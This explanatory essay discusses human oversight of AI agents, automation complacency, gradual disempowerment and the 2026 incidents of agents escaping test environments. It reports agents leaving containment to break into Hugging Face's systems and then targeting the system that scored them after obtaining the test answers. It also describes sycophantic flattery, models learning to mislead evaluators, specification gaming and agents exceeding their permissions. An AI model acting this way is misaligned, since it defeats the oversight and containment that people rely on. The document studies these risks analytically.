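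In the second case, the agent asked its users more questions, whereas Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear that agents will ask fewer. Cursor also measures whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code, which is a tougher test than a click, although a bad edit may stay if nobody reads it. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get past real users than past a benchmark, so it is soon discovered. That is probably true of errors users notice, but the feared loop concerns unnoticed errors.

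A chatbot update is a clearer example of feedback making a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several changes that probably contributed. The small number of users who tried the model before launch had liked it, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The episode shows that training on approval can go wrong without the usual tests catching it. However, these users were rating conversations, which is different from authorising payments as a tired overseer.

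The experiment closest to the feared loop is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble human approval. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more often correct. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

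In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code, which they say made the training unrealistic and highly prone to this kind of exploitation. They fixed the bugs for one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the other experiments, so the question is still open, but the 2024 results are now weak evidence.

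### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had already argued in 2025, in the paper that set out the five-level scale of agents, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. These agents, at the top level of the scale, write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. An invoice agent that could use only the functions its developer had supplied would not count as fully autonomous, even if it paid suppliers all year without any approvals.

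They draw the line at agents that write new code because developers have less control over them. When people have written all of an agent's functions, they can block a dangerous one, for example by preventing any contact with outside parties. An agent that writes its own code could create a security breach that no developer foresaw, or override the controls meant to stop it.

To support this, Mitchell and colleagues gathered claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims under fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how increasing autonomy would affect each one. Risks to privacy, safety and security grew at every step. Some benefits also grew, such as how much and how quickly an agent could help its user. At the highest level of autonomy, they found many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.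 They reached these conclusions by reasoning about the claims and did not measure how often agents cause harm.

They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. The example is a good argument for independent human checks, but the people who made that check could consult other instruments. A manager approving an agent's payments often has only the agent's own report to rely on.

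Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could make up for human error, or that artificial general intelligence would be autonomous by nature and could help solve problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any general intelligence they build. Their strongest argument is the one about unforeseen code. The general finding that risk rises with autonomy is weaker support for a ban at one particular level, because it also counts against the level below.

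As an alternative, they recommended semi-autonomous agents that leave some control with people. The 2026 paper makes that recommendation harder to rely on, because a person who approves everything such an agent proposes adds hardly any protection.

### Objections and replies

Some people expect these effects to fade as users get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs a person to authorise actions in the middle of a running plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but the evidence that people are failing to adapt is thinner. It consists of personal accounts, some of them blog posts, and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. People can also adapt to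 agents without overseeing them well. In a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used an "Always Allow" button to get rid of permission prompts, and so gave up the check those prompts provided.

Others blame poor tools and argue that clearer explanations and richer logs would solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, but reply that reading explanations takes attention that tired reviewers no longer have, that explanations can be wrong or create undue trust, and that no interface can help if employers don't give people time to review.

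This reply is convincing against tools that give the manager more to read, but less so against tools that take over the decision. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic has since made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. The experiment supports the claim that people are bad at approving long series of requests. It also suggests that training them to improve may be a poor use of effort when an automated check does so much better.

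An automated check solves only part of the problem. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to catch, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviewers will have had less everyday practice than before, and Bainbridge made the same point about operators.

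The most ambitious objection is that alignment will make oversight unnecessary, because agents will reliably do what people want. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current laws require oversight anyway, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if the people supplying them are tired. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible when different users want conflicting things. The legal argument is weak, since a law can stay in force after it is no longer needed. The point about conflicting wishes is stronger, though it shows only that people must settle what they want, not that they must check every action.

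The reply also has a gap, because worse oversight does not always mean worse results. If an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments and the manager catches half, 50 get through. If a better agent makes only ten errors, but the manager has grown careless and catches one in twenty, nine or ten get through. The company is much better off despite the worse oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi could answer that the remaining errors may be the unusual and expensive ones, and that a single large fraud could outweigh forty small overpayments. That depends on the agent and the task, so a general argument about attention can't settle it.

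### Remedies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers and employers to take overseers' needs as seriously as agents' abilities. They group their remedies into six types, and the table shows how each applies to the invoice office.

| Type of remedy | Purpose | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Make the person think before approving | The manager writes down whether to pay a disputed invoice before seeing the agent's recommendation |
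| Decision design | Ask for fewer and better-chosen decisions | The agent groups related payments so that the manager can review them together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Detect careless review | The company plants a known bad invoice among the requests |
| Training and exercises | Keep up the underlying skill | The bookkeeper regularly closes a month's books without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Limit tiredness | Two people take turns reviewing, with compulsory breaks |
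| Role design | Give the reviewer a reason to check | The reviewer is not someone whose bonus depends on paying quickly |

Writing down a decision first prevents anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation seen before forming a view. It also leaves a record that the company can later compare with the agent's choices. Planted errors, which the paper calls canaries, test the reviewer directly, and a missed one can trigger a break or retraining. Airport security software tests staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company using canaries would therefore have to keep them rare and tell reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted.

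Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi did not test them on agents. They describe two as new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer gets tired, which could reveal the feared training loop if it exists.

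The remedies also have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. Friction that required one extra minute of thought on each of 400 approvals would add 6 hours 40 minutes to the manager's day, so an office could use it only after deciding which few dozen actions need a person.

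## The view that society will come to depend on agents and lose the power to steer them

Careful oversight takes time, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't. Some researchers think the main danger from AI is this kind of competitive pressure acting on a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over society as AI replaces them in their roles, without any AI seizing power. They think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. They base their argument on economics, history and political science, and report no experiment.

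The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. But companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content even when nobody is protesting. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people less, and the deliberate methods would weaken too, because a strike has little force if the employer can manage without the strikers.

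### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. People therefore shape what businesses produce by doing the work and buying the results. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, which would leave few jobs to move to. Wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as customers. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers.

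They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas and habits have always needed people to pass them on, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. AI systems can now write, recommend and react to material themselves, which partly removes that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly with little prompting. The harm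 was minor, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

States depend on their citizens for taxes and staff. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can quietly soften a harsh rule. Even autocracies have paid for schools because they needed skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations later. They contrast these with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing might come to resemble a rentier state. It could still hold elections while its politicians relied on AI systems to recommend, draft and explain laws.

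Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can influence one another harmfully just as easily as they can correct one another. People usually expect the correction, as when a government regulates an industry, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that speed up the replacement, which would bring them more money to spend on both.

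A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could go on buying things, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. This would replace an economic problem with a political one, which might still be an improvement if the government stayed accountable.

### How two sensible firms end up without approval

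Suppose two wholesalers sell building supplies to the same contractors. At each firm, an AI agent drafts 1,000 price quotes a day, and staff approve every quote before it goes out. At three minutes per quote, approval takes 50 hours a day, which costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. Each firm's staff catch ten bad quotes a day that would have cost the firm $200 each. Approval prevents $2,000 of losses a day and leaves the firm $500 better off.

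The second firm then stops approving quotes. Contractors get its prices in seconds instead of hours, and enough of them switch to move $1,000 a day in profit from the first firm to the second. The table shows the change in each firm's daily profit compared with when both approved their quotes.

| Choice | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | No change | No change |
| Only the second firm drops it | Loses $1,000 | Gains $500 |
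| Both drop it | Loses $500 | Loses $500 |

Once the second firm has dropped approval, the first firm does better by dropping it too, because it then loses $500 a day instead of $1,000. The customers who left for speed come back, but both firms are worse off than before. Neither can bring approval back alone without losing another $500 a day. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each manager has made a reasonable choice, and the contractors like the faster service, but the staff who could recognise a bad quote have moved to other jobs.

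The outcome depends heavily on the numbers. If faster quotes attracted only $400 of profit, the second firm would lose $100 a day by dropping approval and have no reason to do so. If the agents made very few mistakes, approval would cost more than it saved, and both firms would gain by dropping it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, possibly unable to compete at all, but they don't estimate the size of that disadvantage. A rule requiring approval at both firms would remove the advantage of dropping it, but would give each firm a reason to evade the rule.

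Employers have other reasons to use AI instead of people. They pay taxes on human workers and must meet safety and wage rules, few of which apply to AI. People also have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take, so employers may find fewer qualified people and turn to AI sooner.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other organisations, says that each handover to agents can look reasonable and remain well controlled while the handovers together disempower people. Companies are also unlikely to record a loss of dignity or of control over one's life as a business risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals. The wholesalers' directors could meet and reverse a decision, but nobody can do that for society as a whole.

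### Newer versions of the argument

Several papers from 2026 describe particular routes to the same outcome. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one that begins when public debate jumps from one outrage to the next and human deliberation comes to seem slow and wasteful. Institutions then hand more decisions to AI, people get less practice at making them, and the results become harder to challenge, even though people keep their votes. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion that the process becomes irreversible depends on every step occurring.

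*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against independent agents. If these teams did cheaper or better work, they could drive out people working alone, even if the work reflected human values less well. On this account, an office could keep a person in every team and gradually move away from human values anyway.

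*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue for taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It says most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little say in government. They are better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution. Norway complicates the comparison because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it also still taxes its citizens' work. Timing may therefore matter, as the case for an early tax assumes.

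### Ownership, votes and better agents

In rough notes published as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. People would still own companies, land and shares, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He expects wealth and power to end up with a small group of people, which would be a serious harm but a different one from everyone losing power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

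One reply is that ownership protects people only while somebody enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments needs the courts and the government to keep protecting those investments. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owners can be displaced, though in that case other humans displaced them. Rule by a few hundred owners and a system that nobody steers might feel much the same to an office manager with no shares. But the remedies would differ, because citizens can try to break up a monopoly or tax its owners.

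People might be able to correct course through votes and laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may keep these powers formally after losing them in practice. British laws still need the monarch's assent, for example, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The comparison is also awkward for their argument, because the Crown lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, which were neither gradual nor hard to notice.

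*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, an office that relies on its invoice agent is dependent but not permanently disempowered, as long as it could hire a bookkeeper again. Most evidence about delegation concerns the loss of influence and reveals little about whether people could regain it.

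Reliable agents might even give citizens more power. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues include similar AI delegates among their remedies. Davidson goes further and argues that well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. Truthful AI advisers could also warn political leaders and company executives that they were about to lose power. He thinks those leaders could coordinate, because few countries and companies lead AI development.

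Better alignment would not have helped the two wholesalers, because their agents did exactly what each firm wanted and the harm came from competition between the firms. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift away from what people want even when each AI system follows its instructions. Truthful advice might help the wholesalers see the problem, but they would still need a way to hold each other to an agreement. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard that would be, and neither has measured it.

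Davidson also thinks a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a gradual loss of control would weaken the means of responding, such as independent media and a government that needs its voters. Waiting is reasonable if the early stages are visible and reversible, but much riskier if the first clear sign is that protests no longer work.

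Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. It depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas historically people have fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He argues that the feedback in the scenario only makes things worse, and that fear of advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Some resistance already exists. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

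The objection weakens any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It is less damaging to the claim that competition pushes society towards it, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and think people can still intervene. Opposing a local data centre also doesn't give people control over how businesses use agents.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Under the gradual-drift argument, people could lose the power to steer agents without anyone wanting that to happen. In late 2026, however, people in the AI industry began arguing publicly about whether humans should deliberately hand decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told a Harvard audience in October that much of the industry expected machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI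 Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people held this view because they considered the outcome inevitable rather than good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he considered it much better than everyone dying.

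The dispute became more heated on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report based partly on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

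Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, but Axios stood by its report. Castro reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if another arrangement would be more efficient. He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable for many such tasks. But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses, including those that threaten severe job losses or let AI develop its successors without enough human supervision.

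Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman set out the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability.

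These public positions are closer than the argument suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject government by AI, and their companies all sell or develop systems that take over human work. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). All these executives have a commercial interest in how the public sees their companies, so their statements are better evidence of what they are willing to promise than of what they will do.

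Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for a single decision, but gradual disempowerment would consist largely of completed tasks. Nobody at the two wholesalers decided that AI should run the building trade. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code by September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's staff haven't necessarily lost control of the code, but their control now depends on reviewing and directing work they no longer do themselves. Amodei's proposed limits address part of this problem, particularly where AI develops new AI.

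### What experts expect and how much people use AI now

Many technology experts expect AI to have a much larger influence on people's lives. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* reports a 2026 survey of 386 of them by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the survey, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years. Once AI is significantly more advanced, 56% thought it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% thought it would do so for nearly half. About 45% expected people to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, while about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient.

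The experts were not a random sample, so the percentages can't be extended to experts in general. The second question also combines influence, such as a navigation app suggesting a route, with control, such as an agent paying suppliers without approval. Someone who expects AI to give a lot of advice and someone who expects people to lose power could both have given the same answer.

Use of AI at work is still uneven. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures suggest that the economy does not yet run on agents, but they don't count against a forecast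 about the effects of competition over the coming decades.

The surveys also don't measure dependence. They cover AI in general, so they count an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email as a user, just like one whose agent places orders unsupervised. Someone who uses AI every day might be able to stop more easily than a company that uses a single agent for payroll. Frequency of use also doesn't show who makes the final decision, or whether anyone could still do the work by hand.

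Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would come closer to measuring this dependence, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. An office could run a simpler test by switching off its agents for a week and checking whether its suppliers still get paid.

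## The view that current failures are engineering problems

Many engineers see no need to rethink the relationship between people and machines. They think an AI agent does what its goals, permissions and surroundings allow, so when it causes harm, someone should narrow its permissions, fix its surroundings and establish who was responsible for both. If an office's agent pays a fraudster, for example, they would say the office failed to secure its payments.

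The two sides argue over a series of incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) lists related disclosures by Meta, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Google reported a similar case in September.

Headlines called the agents "rogue". People who object to that description make three independent claims, which they often treat as one. The first is that the incidents had preventable causes. The second is that the word "rogue" implies that software has intentions and shifts blame away from the companies that run it. The third is that the agents behaved as they did because they lack general intelligence.

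### Goals, permissions and surroundings

In *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (2026), the technology writer Rod Trent argues that a misbehaving agent is doing what someone told it or allowed it to do. He compares it to a navigation system asked for the fastest way to the airport. A human driver knows not to cut through a park, but a system that only minimises time may route the car through one if that is quicker. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying a goal as written in a way its author never intended. An agent told to clear every invoice by Friday might approve the doubtful ones, because approval counts as clearing them.

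Permissions can be as badly specified as goals. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, traces this to the way someone had set the assistant's authority. The settings limited which part of the booking system the assistant could call, but not whose reservation it could change. The coalition recommends tying every action to four things, which would look like this in the invoice office:

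| What the permission specifies | Example in the office |
|---|---|
| Principal: on whose behalf the agent acts | The office manager |
| Action: what the agent may do | Schedule a payment |
| Resource: what it may act on | The bank account already on file for this supplier |
| Condition: when it may do so | The amount matches an approved order |

An agent with only this permission could not pay the $1,240 invoice with the new account number, however convincing the supplier's email was. The coalition also wants each agent to pass on less authority than it has when it delegates to another. If the office's agent passed a foreign invoice to a currency agent, the second agent would receive permission only for that transfer.

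The AISI case fits this account well. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. The test environment worked as its builders intended, but it let the agents do more than the institute meant to authorise, so they did not have to escape from it. In *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026), David Sancho, a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, draws the same lesson from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

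This approach works without a theory of what happens inside the model, just as a bank can limit the cash in a drawer without knowing why a cashier might steal it. The approach also makes responsibility easier to trace, since somebody chose each permission. It is easier to test, since the bank either rejects a bad payment or lets it through. An office that narrows an agent's permissions also needs fewer approvals from its manager.

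### Whether anyone could have prevented the incidents

Security experts quickly said the incidents were avoidable. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, from early August 2026, quotes Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, blaming "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI had also deliberately relaxed their models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Ram Varadarajan, Acalvio's chief executive, told Axios that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model".

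CSO Online, a trade publication, put similar questions to half a dozen security professionals in October. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post summarising the article, reports that they blamed the companies for neglecting containment practices known since the 1990s. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought the OpenAI agents got out because of poor configuration, not exceptional cleverness. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in went unnoticed for days. By contrast, the French developer Mistral noticed one of its models trying to operate outside its test environment and cut it off. The experts also complained that AI companies treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, a field in which they consider themselves the authorities, and so reject advice from people who have built security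 defences for decades.

Some practitioners had seen the problem years earlier. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of the security company Horizon3.ai describes a prototype agent that strayed beyond a co-founder's home network in 2019. Evan Peña of the security company Armadin says his team had to learn how to give its agents guardrails, context and rules of engagement. If small companies had already learned this from their own mistakes, large companies could have asked them for advice.

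Most of these experts work for companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to call the incidents security failures. They are also judging in hindsight, when the cause of any accident looks obvious. A configuration error is easier to prevent than a flaw that nobody knows about.

Still, the claim holds up well for the incidents themselves. Someone could have disconnected Anthropic's models from the internet, and AISI could have given its agents less access. OpenAI's case is the hardest to call a simple mistake, but the company says its staff saw signs of agents leaving their test environments as early as May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone could have acted on those signs even without foreseeing the particular weakness.

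Whether the whole class of incident is preventable is a separate question. Several well-funded developers and a government institute, all with capable engineers, had similar failures within a few months. Either they were all careless in similar ways or something about the work makes such mistakes likely.

### Preventable accidents that keep happening

Industrial safety researchers have argued about this for decades. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators therefore believed the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

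A light showing the valve's actual position could have prevented the accident. Better communication could have prevented it too. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had caught it in time, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

The sociologist Charles Perrow nevertheless argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems make such accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone understands what is happening. Investigators can name a preventable cause after each accident, but engineers cannot list all the causes beforehand. Any one accident can therefore be preventable even if the rate of such accidents is built into the system.

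Agents have some of the features that worried Perrow. An invoice agent connects an inbox, an order system and a bank account that previously only a bookkeeper linked. It also acts quickly, and its early errors can cascade. A company could fix every fault it found and still face combinations of emails, tools and permissions that it had never tested.

Aviation gives more reason for optimism. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife after one captain began his take-off without clearance, and 583 people died. Although the captain could have prevented the collision by waiting, the aviation industry also changed its procedures. It standardised the phrases that pilots and controllers use about take-off, and it trained junior crew to challenge their captains. Partly because of changes like these, flights became far less likely to end in a fatal accident than they were in the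 1970s. Redesigning a system can therefore reduce the dangers built into it.

The example supports the engineering view only if engineering includes how people work together, because a rule about when a co-pilot must object sets out who decides and who checks. An office that made similar rules for its invoice agent would be solving an engineering problem and also changing the relationship between its staff and their tools.

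Aircraft also stay in service for decades, which gives airlines time to learn how they fail. AI companies change their models, and the access they give them, much faster. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Anthropic now grants such access routinely. It divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the model's capabilities and access.

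A more dependable agent can therefore bring more risk. Suppose an office's agent fails badly on one task in 1,000 and each failure costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $2 per task. A newer model fails on only one task in 5,000, so the office lets it make bank transfers, and each failure now costs $20,000. The expected loss rises to $4 per task, although the agent fails a fifth as often. Anthropic, which profits from adoption, still thinks the balance favours it, because agents now do work that once took a person or a whole team, and going without them is expensive.

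### Whether better security will be enough

The strongest reply to the security experts comes from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records from the incident. They are Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, published on 1 September, reports Cotra's view that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra argues that the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find new holes.

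Cotra bases this on what the agents did after they found the answers to their test. They kept working together and turned their attention to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it.

This counts against the idea that the agents were merely completing the task they had been set, since they already had the answers. It is still compatible with Trent's account, because developers train agents to score well, and an agent pursuing a score might interfere with the scoring. But then the problem lies partly in what training has produced, and a more secure environment would not fix that.

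The evidence has limits. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the break-in. Cotra said they did not think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The three researchers also focused on a single week in July.

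One answer engineers have for Cotra is that good security does not require guards who are cleverer than the agent. Antani and Peña recommend treating agents like insider threats (employees who might misuse their access) by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do. A company can protect itself against a brilliant accountant by requiring a second signature on large transfers. Ryan McCurdy, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, wants access to be "explicit, temporary, least privileged", with an independent check at every boundary an agent could cross. An agent that got past one barrier would face a second. Engineers can also answer that defenders can use better models too, so six months of progress need not favour the agents.

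Another answer is that training agents not to cheat is engineering too. Cotra's own remedy includes a new science and minimum standards that would leave models with no motivation to cheat on tests, as well as rules for every developer. Cotra and the security experts seem to disagree more about whether existing engineering methods are enough than about whether engineers can help.

Some people in the security industry share Cotra's doubts. Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity argues in SC Media's *AI isn't the problem, we are* (2026) that restricting privileges is the wrong target and that companies should govern agency itself, which is much harder. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) warns that traditional controls are not enough, because agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI expects agents to probe whatever contains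 them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls agents "a qualitative shift in how software operates". The forum, an industry body, also promotes technical safeguards, so a person can favour engineering remedies without believing that agents are ordinary software.

### From test environments to offices

The most dependable way to contain an agent is to cut it off from the internet completely. A laboratory can, in principle, do this with a test environment, but an office can't do it with an invoice agent, which is useless without an inbox and some way of paying. People who use agents for everyday work therefore have to decide how much access is worth the risk.

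On the other hand, ordinary businesses do not usually ask an agent to attack anything. Alspach (2026) acknowledges in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to companies that don't test advanced models for hacking ability. Executives told Alspach that the incidents still carry lessons, chiefly that a business should not rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards to meet its needs.

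Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit everything their agents do. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything the agents do. This supports the engineers' claim that companies have skipped basic precautions, even though nobody in the field disputes the advice to take them.

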